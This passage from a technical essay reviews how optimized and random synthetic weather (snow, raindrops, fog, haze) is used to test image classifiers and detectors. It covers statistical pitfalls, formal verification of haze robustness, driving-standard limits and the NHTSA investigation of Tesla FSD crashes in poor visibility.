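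| Tested model | Clean | Unoptimized snow | Tuned on ResNet-50 | Tuned on ViT-small | Tuned on ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Tuned on Swin-small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 38.1% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 78.6% | 55.5% | 0.8% | 50.2% | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 81.4% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 0.6% | 63.6% |
| Swin-small | 71.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 48.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |

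Compared with clean photographs, unoptimized snow lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and slightly raised the accuracy of two of the other models. Snow optimized against the tested model reduced that model's accuracy to 3.4% or less.

This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the arrangement. Snow that lowers accuracy by only four images in 1,000 must be very faint or very sparse, and the random snow in ImageNet-C lowers it far more. The search may therefore have made the 2023 snow heavier as well as rearranging it. Brighter flakes aren't always necessary, because the flakes in the 2019–2020 examples grew fainter during optimization, but those examples came from a different version of the attack.

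A tester could separate the effect of the flakes' arrangement from the effect of heavy snow by keeping each optimized flake's brightness but shuffling the flakes among the positions. If the shuffled snow were harmless, the failures would depend on the arrangement. If it caused nearly as many errors, the failures would be due mainly to how heavy the snow is.

The transfer results show that the arrangement is at least partly specific to one model. Snow tuned on another model caused a fifth to two-thirds of the damage caused by snow tuned on the tested model. ResNet-50 was the most vulnerable, losing 37 to 46 percentage points, while ConvNeXt-V2-tiny lost 17 to 19.

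Snow tuned on Swin-small did the most damage to all three of the other models. One likely reason is that the search has to make larger changes when the model has some resistance. In 2019–2020, Kang and colleagues noticed that many attacks looked slight against ordinary models but produced obvious distortions against models trained to resist them. If the same is true of the 2023 snow, some of this transfer may come from heavier snow rather than from a pattern the models share.

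### Water on a pane of glass

Liu and colleagues used real water drops in random positions. They sprayed small drops onto a sheet of glass and held it in front of a camera pointed at a computer screen, which showed one clean photograph at a time. They kept the camera and screen fixed, moved and turned the glass at random, and recorded five seconds of video for each photograph. They counted a success if the classifier gave a wrong answer on at least one frame.

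The drops fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 92% of photographs from the NIPS 2017 collection. They fooled separate ResNet-18 classifiers on 54% of Chinese traffic signs (TT-100K) and 59% of German ones (GTSRB). Nobody tuned the drops, so ordinary water can fool these classifiers. How often it does so is much less clear, because the any-frame rule gives each image many chances to be misclassified.

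If each of n frames has an independent probability p of causing an error, then

success per video = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, five seconds contain 150 frames. If the frames were independent, a 50% success rate per video would require errors on only about 0.5% of them. Liu and colleagues don't give their frame rate, and neighbouring frames are not independent, because the glass moves only a little between them. If the drops effectively formed ten independent arrangements in five seconds, the same success rate would require errors on a much larger share of frames.

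| Photographs | Success per video | Error per frame, 150 independent frames | Error per frame, 10 independent arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIPS 2017 | 92% | 1.7% | 22% |
| TT-100K | 54% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| GTSRB | 59% | 0.6% | 8.5% |

Without assuming independence, the possible range is even wider. For TT-100K, the average error rate would be 0.36% if each successful video contained one bad frame out of 150, and 54% if every frame in those videos were bad. Liu and colleagues could determine the actual rate by counting the bad frames in the videos they already have.

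In four of the five misread traffic signs shown in the paper, the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer was below 54%. This is consistent with drops that are only just enough to cause an error, but five examples can't show what is typical.

Two controls are missing, and one matters much more than the other. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they excluded photographs that the classifier got wrong without drops. ResNet-50 has 76.13% accuracy without drops, so about 24% of photographs might have counted as successes automatically. Even if all of them did, the success rate on the rest would be about 89%. For the traffic signs, where clean accuracy is about 98%, correcting for this would change the success rate by only about a percentage point.

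The more serious gap is the lack of a video filmed through dry glass. Filming a screen can add patterns and shift colours, and a moving pane can add reflections. If those effects caused an error on only 0.5% of frames, 53% of the videos would contain an error without any water, which is almost as high as the result for TT-100K. Repeating the recordings with a dry pane would show how much of the success rate is due to the drops.

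The sample also seems small. Every success rate with real drops is a whole number, which suggests 100 photographs per collection. If so, the true rate for TT-100K, reported as 54%, could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%. Liu and colleagues did not match the drops to any rainfall, and they note that the result depends on the size and density of the drops. In real rain, wipers would also clear some of the drops from a windscreen.

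### A generator trained on real drops

Photographing real drops is slow, so Liu and colleagues also built AdvRD, the raindrop generator mentioned earlier. They trained this network on 1,119 pairs of photographs taken with and without drops. It takes a clean photograph and 64 random numbers and produces a version with drops. Its training uses two other networks. One distinguishes generated drops from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. The other is a classifier, and the generator's score improves when its drops raise the classifier's loss to a set target.

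The attack tunes only the 64 numbers, taking up to ten gradient steps from each of up to 25 random starting points. Without access to gradients, it draws random sets of 64 numbers until one fools the model.

The gradient search fooled the four classifiers used in both tests on 88% to 91% of photographs, and random draws fooled them on 48% to 59%. Random draws succeeded far more often here than with ImageNet-UA's snow, probably because each drop distorts a large area. But these draws don't measure chance alone, because the generator had already learned to fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues report that before they added the classifier to the training, only a small share of the generated images misled a model. They give no figure for that share, which would be the best measure of chance alone.

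Photographs also differ greatly in how easily random draws disrupt them. In one test, the success rate was 63.4% with 25 draws and 67.1% with 35. If every photograph had the same chance of failing on each draw, the rate with 35 draws would have been about 76%. Some photographs must therefore fail quickly while others withstand almost every draw. The same is probably true of the videos of real drops. If so, the average error per frame is higher than the formula suggests, because a few vulnerable photographs fail on many frames.

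Liu and colleagues checked how realistic the generated raindrops were with FID, the distance measure described earlier. They split the real raindrop photographs into two random halves and added generated drops to the clean versions of the first half. These images were about as far from the second half as the real first half was (a ratio of 1.02), so Liu and colleagues concluded that generated drops have almost the same distribution as real ones.

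However, the two halves show different scenes, which probably accounts for most of both distances. Generated drops could be noticeably wrong and still add little to the distance. A stricter test would compare the generated images with the real photographs of the same scenes, so that only the drops differed, and would use photographs that the generator had not seen in training.

### Training on generated drops helps with real ones

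The strongest evidence for optimized weather comes from retraining. Liu and colleagues retrained each classifier with AdvRD drops on half of its images, then repeated the test with real water.

| Photographs | Success with real drops, before | Success with real drops, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIPS 2017 | 92% | 69% | 76.13% | 73.37% |
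| TT-100K | 54% | 27% | 98.11% | 99.67% |
| GTSRB | 59% | 37% | 97.52% | 98.99% |

Even with only 100 photographs per collection, drops of 22 to 27 points are too large to be chance. The any-frame rule also understates the improvement. If the 150 frames were independent, the error rate per frame would fall by about half on all three collections, including NIPS 2017, where the success rate per video fell by only a quarter.

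Defenders of optimized fog and snow need results like this, because training on artificial weather reduced errors caused by real water. But the result doesn't show that the optimization was necessary, since Liu and colleagues didn't train a classifier on unoptimized drops from the same generator, which might have worked just as well. The higher clean accuracy on traffic signs is a hint that they might have, because training on varied images often improves a classifier in general.

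### Choosing where the drops fall

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) compared random and chosen positions for simulated drops on a camera lens. Each drop blurs and bends the part of the image behind it. The search adds drops one at a time, trying random positions in the regions that most influence the classifier and keeping the position that causes the most errors. It uses one pattern for all photographs of a given class rather than tailoring the drops to each one.

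With 10 drops, the average accuracy of the classifier VGG-19 fell from 100% to 72%, and with 40 drops it fell to 39%. Placing 40 drops takes only 80 coordinates, far fewer numbers than an optimized snowfall needs. In one illustrated comparison, random drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, another arrangement the search did not select lowered it by 23, and the chosen arrangement lowered it by 60.

Since the same program drew all the drops, the comparison suggests that position matters a great deal, but it includes only one example of each kind. Guesmi and colleagues call the random drops "natural rain", but those drops are simulated too. Measuring accuracy on 1,000 random arrangements, with the same number and size of drops, would be more useful. If ten of them lowered accuracy by 60 points, the chosen pattern would be a one-in-a-hundred event that any rainy drive could produce. If the worst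 lowered it by 25, the chosen pattern would be well beyond what chance ordinarily produces.

Fog leaves even less room for tailoring when only its thickness and brightness can change. In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, Ozdag, Raj and colleagues added uniform fog to German street scenes, using distances calculated from pairs of cameras. They varied the two settings without using gradients. For each scene, they kept the failing version closest to the original.

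Ozdag and colleagues list 62 scenes in which fog changed the Inception classifier's label, often to something absurd such as a submarine or a washbasin. The fog had no pattern, so a coordinated pattern can't explain these changes. But they don't report how many scenes they tried, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 62 cases.

Many of the fogs are also extreme. In 42 of the 62 scenes, the mildest failing fog had a brightness of 1.0 (pure white). The real daytime fog that Mohamed and Huang analysed was darker on average. A changed label also isn't always an error. Inception gives a whole street scene one label, so one scene's change from "traffic light" to "minivan" could be correct if the street also contained a minivan.

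### Do optimized scores predict performance in real weather?

Outdoor photographs are the final check. Agnihotri and colleagues found that random synthetic snow predicted how models ranked in real snow (a correlation of 0.867), but synthetic fog poorly predicted how they ranked in real fog (0.349). *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers much of the same material, also found a strong relationship for snow and a weak one for fog.

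Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of network designs trained on the street scenes used for this comparison. With 26 independent models, the measured correlation of 0.349 for fog would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.65. For snow, the range would be 0.72 to 0.94. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is greater. The data therefore support using synthetic snow to rank models, but can't show whether synthetic fog ranks them moderately well or is useless for this purpose.

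These correlations are also weak evidence of how often a system fails. Agnihotri and colleagues score each model by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. If a model marks 80 pixels as car, the true car covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the overlap is 60/100, or 0.6. The published score averages this overlap over all classes. A model can score well on road, sky and buildings and still miss a distant pedestrian in fog, so an average overlap can't be converted into a rate of missed pedestrians.

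All the synthetic weather in that comparison was random. Agnihotri and colleagues leave adversarial attacks to future work, so their results don't show whether optimized weather would predict performance in real weather better or worse. The reversal between two ResNet-50 models described earlier gives some reason to expect worse. It comes from a larger comparison, in which Kang and colleagues tested six versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on their own eight attacks, with and without optimization.

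| Training | Errors on ImageNet-C (AlexNet = 100) | Accuracy, unoptimized attacks | Accuracy, optimized attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Against pixel attacks (limit on total change) | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Against pixel attacks (limit on each pixel) | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

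AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup train a model on altered or blended photographs without searching for the worst ones. Among the three resulting models and the ordinary one, higher scores on unoptimized attacks tended to go with higher scores on optimized attacks (a correlation of 0.80). Adding the two models trained against pixel attacks changes the correlation to −0.86, because those two are the best on optimized attacks and the worst on everything else.

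Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and snow is the only weather among the eight attacks. But the reversal shows that the answer can depend on which models a tester includes. A convincing study would run optimized snow and fog on the models that Agnihotri and colleagues have already tested in real weather, add several trained against pixel attacks, and report the correlations separately for the two groups. With 26 models, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.39 to be distinguishable from chance. Optimized snow would be worth the extra computation only if its correlation exceeded the 0.867 that random snow already achieves.

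## What a safety claim can rest on

After running weather tests, a developer might claim that a system works throughout a stated range of fog, that a search has found a dangerous failure, or that training has made the system safer. Optimized weather can help support all three claims, but each also needs evidence that a search cannot provide.

### Checking every fog in a range

Suppose a developer claims that a detector works in all uniform fog with a visibility of 50 metres or more. A single failure inside that range refutes the claim, and a search is a good way to find one. A failure in patchy haze doesn't refute it, because the claim covers only uniform fog. If the search finds nothing, the developer still needs a certificate, which is a proof that no setting in the range changes the model's answer.

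Formal verification can provide one when there are very few settings. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied it to haze with a single setting, ε:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is clear, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. If everything in the picture is equally far away, this is the scattering formula from the first section, with ε = 1 − t.

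The proof works because the networks consist of simple units that output either their input or zero. As ε rises, every pixel changes linearly, so the network's scores also change linearly, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose the margin, which is the correct label's lead over its closest rival, is 0.3 at ε = 0, −0.1 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.2, with straight lines between. The network then fails whenever ε is between 0.075 and 0.133, although a tester who tried only 0 and 0.2 would see two correct answers. The lowest margin always falls at a bend or at an end of the range, so checking that finite set of points shows whether the network fails anywhere in the range.

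Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a program that writes the network and the haze formula as constraints. It searches for any ε up to a chosen limit at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that none exists, the network gives the right label in every haze up to that limit.

In one example, a small network classified a photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. The table adds the visibility that each ε would represent if the truck were 10 metres away, using the 5% threshold.

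| ε | Visibility, truck at 10 m | Network's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 584 m | Truck |
| 0.0723 | 399 m | Automobile |
| 0.10 | 284 m | Automobile |
| 0.15 | 184 m | Automobile |
| 0.18 | 151 m | Truck |
| 0.20 | 134 m | Truck |
| 0.365 | 66 m | Bird |

The network fails in thin fog, recovers as the fog thickens, and then fails again. Ordinary testing found only the failure at 0.365. It used a binary search, which halves the range at each step. For the search to end at 0.365, the network must have been correct at 0.25, and from there the search tried only thicker fog.

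However, testing ε in steps of 0.05 would have found the first failure with 20 images. The example shows that binary search is unsafe when failures can appear and disappear as ε increases, but not that testers always need a proof. A proof becomes valuable when the failing range is so narrow that it could fall between the tested values.

### What the proof leaves out

Paterson and colleagues formally verified only small networks that were not very accurate. The one that misread the truck classified only 49% of clear CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verification covered only haze, on 30 images from each of two collections. The researchers also tested more accurate networks with haze and blur, but did not formally verify them.

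The proof also covers only images that match the haze formula exactly. One traffic-sign classifier classified a sign correctly until ε reached 0.623, but deliberately changing each pixel of the clear image by about 0.002, or half a brightness level out of 255, was enough to make it fail. Real cameras add noise of that size. This noise is random and therefore much less harmful than a deliberately chosen change, but the proof doesn't cover it.

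Resistance to tiny pixel changes was also a poor guide to resistance to haze. On another sign, two classifiers had the same pixel limit of 0.002, yet one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. With the sign 30 metres away, the first would fail at a visibility of about 150 metres and the second at about 350.

A classifier can pass a robustness test for the wrong reason. The two most accurate sign classifiers labelled a completely fogged image as one particular speed limit, so they seemed almost unaffected by haze on signs showing that limit, even when the haze hid the sign. The upper end of a claimed range should therefore depend on both what people can still recognize and where the model fails.

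Adding a second setting for the fog's brightness A is easy. If c stands for ε × A, each pixel becomes (1 − ε) × old pixel + c, and c has to lie between ε times the darkest allowed fog and ε times the brightest. These conditions are all linear in ε and c, so the same kind of proof works. Depth is harder to add because the transmission of each object in a street scene is exp(−βd), which curves at a different rate for each distance d. A verifier would have to enclose these curves between straight lines, and loose enclosures can make it reject a safe network.

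A safety claim can also rest on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly the margin can change with ε. Suppose the margin never changes by more than 20 per unit of ε. If a tester checks ε in steps of 0.01, every untested value lies within 0.005 of a tested one, so their margins differ by at most 0.1. A margin above 0.1 at every tested value then rules out failures in between, provided the tester can prove the bound.

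*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends formal verification to camera movement in three dimensions. In its case study, a runway classifier was vulnerable to such movement. The paper describes existing methods as covering only a narrow part of what can change when a camera forms an image. Verifying robustness to realistic fog over a whole street scene therefore still seems some way off.

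A proof that a detector works throughout a range of fog covers only one photograph, so the developer still has to test a sample of scenes. If the detector passes on all of 30 randomly chosen scenes, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would pass on at least about 90% of similar scenes. Raising that figure to 99% takes 299 scenes without a failure, and raising it to 99.9% takes 2,995.

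### Writing the range in measurable terms

A developer has to say which fog a safety claim covers before anyone can check it. For an automated vehicle, that statement belongs in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a common set of categories and a format for describing an operational design domain.

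The ISO standard has separate clauses for wind, rainfall, snowfall and particulates (matter suspended in the air, such as dust). It also has a clause on "objective boundaries", which suits measurable limits such as visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour. But it sets no basic test procedures for these conditions and no requirements for monitoring them on the road. A developer could therefore specify a precise visibility limit and still have no reliable way for the car to detect when visibility falls below it.

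ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation, such as when fog hides a lorry from a working camera. The standard sets out a process for finding such conditions and reducing the risk, but developers choose and justify their own weather limits. A search for optimized weather could help find these conditions, as long as someone then checks whether they can occur.

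A visibility limit is also incomplete without a speed. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It stops in about 28 metres from 50 km/h and about 97 metres from 110 km/h. When visibility is 100 metres, an object 28 metres away keeps 44% of its contrast, while one 97 metres away keeps only 5%. A developer could reasonably claim that the detector works in this fog at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the car would have to start reacting when the object was almost at the limit of what anyone can see.

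A useful claim might cover driving at up to 50 km/h in daytime fog, with visibility of at least 100 metres and a stated limit on how much the fog's density varies along the road. A search can test this claim because these limits define the perturbation set.

### Accident or attack?

A developer might instead report that a search found a dangerous weather failure. Whether this is a safety or security problem depends on what could produce the image that caused the failure outside the laboratory.

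For a safety claim about accidents, the developer needs to show that weather could produce the failing image, or another image that fails for the same reason. Nobody controls where snowflakes fall, so a failure that disappears when the flakes are rearranged is unlikely to matter on the road. A failure that persists across many arrangements deserves attention, even if the first image found was unnatural.

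As Goodfellow argued, rarity hardly matters for an attack, so the question is how much of the image the attacker can control. An attacker who can alter the camera's data can change any pixel, and has no reason to imitate fog unless people or software inspect the images and let ordinary weather through. The right defence is to protect the data, and a model that handles real fog well may still be easy to fool by altering that data.

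Someone who can reach only the lens or windscreen has much less control. For the small car camera in the section on blur (6 mm lens, 3 mm opening, pixels 0.003 mm wide), the lens formula given there shows that a speck on glass 50 mm in front of the lens blurs into a disk about 120 pixels across. The attacker could add broad smudges but not the fine patterns that many pixel attacks use. The smudges would also stay in place while the scene moved behind them, so the same smudges would have to work on many images in a row.

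Optimized drops in a few chosen positions are a plausible model of someone tampering with the lens or the glass in front of it. A separate haze value at each pixel is plausible only if an attacker can alter the image data. Neither result supports a claim about accidents without further tests.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes a car using cameras alone, while the driver has to supervise. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) documents four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility, from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

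On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA had announced neither by early December 2026. Its opening document for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

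The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

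Most tests of optimized weather would miss this problem because they score only the detector. A car whose detector fails in dense fog may still be safe if it slows down or warns the driver in time. A more relevant search would look for fog in which the detector misses a vehicle and the warning system gives no warning.

NHTSA asks Tesla similar questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, it requests measurements such as "visibility range, fog density". It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize, and how long it takes to recognize the others and alert the driver. The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and leaves out conditions the car can clear, such as ordinary rain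 that the wipers remove.

It also asks Tesla whether a series of public statements are accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Taken literally, that claim has no visibility limit, so a single failure in any weather would refute it. A tester could not use it to tell a defect from fog too thick for anyone to drive in.

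The investigation is good evidence that ordinary conditions can precede crashes, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Nine crashes could be many or few depending on how far these cars drove in poor visibility, and NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, not mileage in fog. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

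The record also doesn't show whether optimized fog would have predicted these crashes. The agency's summaries give no visibility or density for any of them. Two of the three named conditions, glare and dust, hardly appear in the searches described so far. A renderer could imitate uniform dust with the haze formula and a brownish A, but glare depends on the sun's position, the lens and the camera's exposure. A developer who tests only fog, snow and rain, however thoroughly, would leave out a condition that the agency has named since the start.

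### Has training made the system safer?

Developers often respond to a failure by retraining the system or changing its software. If the model then makes fewer errors on optimized fog, it has become more robust to that kind of fog. The earlier raindrop experiments suggest that such training can also help with real water.

A safety claim needs evidence closer to real driving. NHTSA asks Tesla for both the expected and the actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update, and the difference matters. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented them.

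Even if it had, confirming this from crash records would take a long time. Suppose nine crashes occurred before an update and six in an equal amount of similar driving afterwards. If the risk had not changed, there would still be about a 30% chance that six or fewer of the fifteen crashes fell in the second period. To have an 80% chance of confirming a one-third reduction, a developer would need to expect about 116 crashes before the update and 78 after it. Nobody should wait for that many crashes, so developers need measures that respond sooner, such as how often the system misses vehicles in recorded fog and how many seconds of warning the driver gets.

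Those measures have to include false alarms. If visibility is poor in 0.4% of driving minutes, and a warning system catches 95% of those minutes but also sounds in 2% of clear ones, 100,000 minutes of driving will produce 380 correct warnings and 1,992 false ones. About five warnings in six are then false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Raising the warning threshold could nearly eliminate false alarms, but the system would then miss more real fog. Tests with optimized fog only measure missed warnings, so a system that warned all the time would pass every one.

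The letter requests counts of correct and false detections, the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, and details of any trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced unnecessary braking. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A more accurate detector would do little for safety if drivers didn't notice its warnings.

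Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash reductions and false alarms.

For optimized weather, the most useful addition would be the comparison suggested earlier, between training on optimized fog and the same amount of training on random fog. The developer should test both resulting models on clear roads as well as in real fog, to count false alarms too.

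### Odd-looking failures and impossible ones

A developer with limited time might dismiss a real weakness because the image that revealed it looks odd, which can leave a dangerous car on the road. The developer might also repair a failure that no weather could cause. That wastes effort and, as the earlier retraining experiments with pixel noise showed, can make a model worse at handling other distortions.

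Suppose, for illustration, that a follow-up check on a failure costs 1 unit, a repair costs 20 and leaving a real weakness in place costs 1,000. If the check is always right, checking first costs less on average than ignoring the failure when the chance of a real weakness is above about 0.1%, and less than repairing at once when that chance is below 95%. Most optimized failures probably fall between those values, so checking first makes more sense than dismissing the image or retraining on it straight away.

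The checks described earlier, such as shuffling the flakes or replacing patchy haze with uniform haze, can be easy to run, but any of them can be wrong. For example, a failure that vanishes in uniform haze could still occur at the sharp edge of a real fog bank, so a tester who used only that check would sometimes dismiss a real weakness.

A search can find a new snowfall that causes a failure for almost every photograph, and checking thousands of them separately would soon take more work than a repair. Grouping failures by what they have in common, such as a missed dark car at low contrast, and checking a few from each group is more practical. Testers can start with the failures that have the most serious consequences. If a car brakes for both trucks and automobiles, confusing the two in thin haze may make no difference, but mistaking a truck for a bird might.
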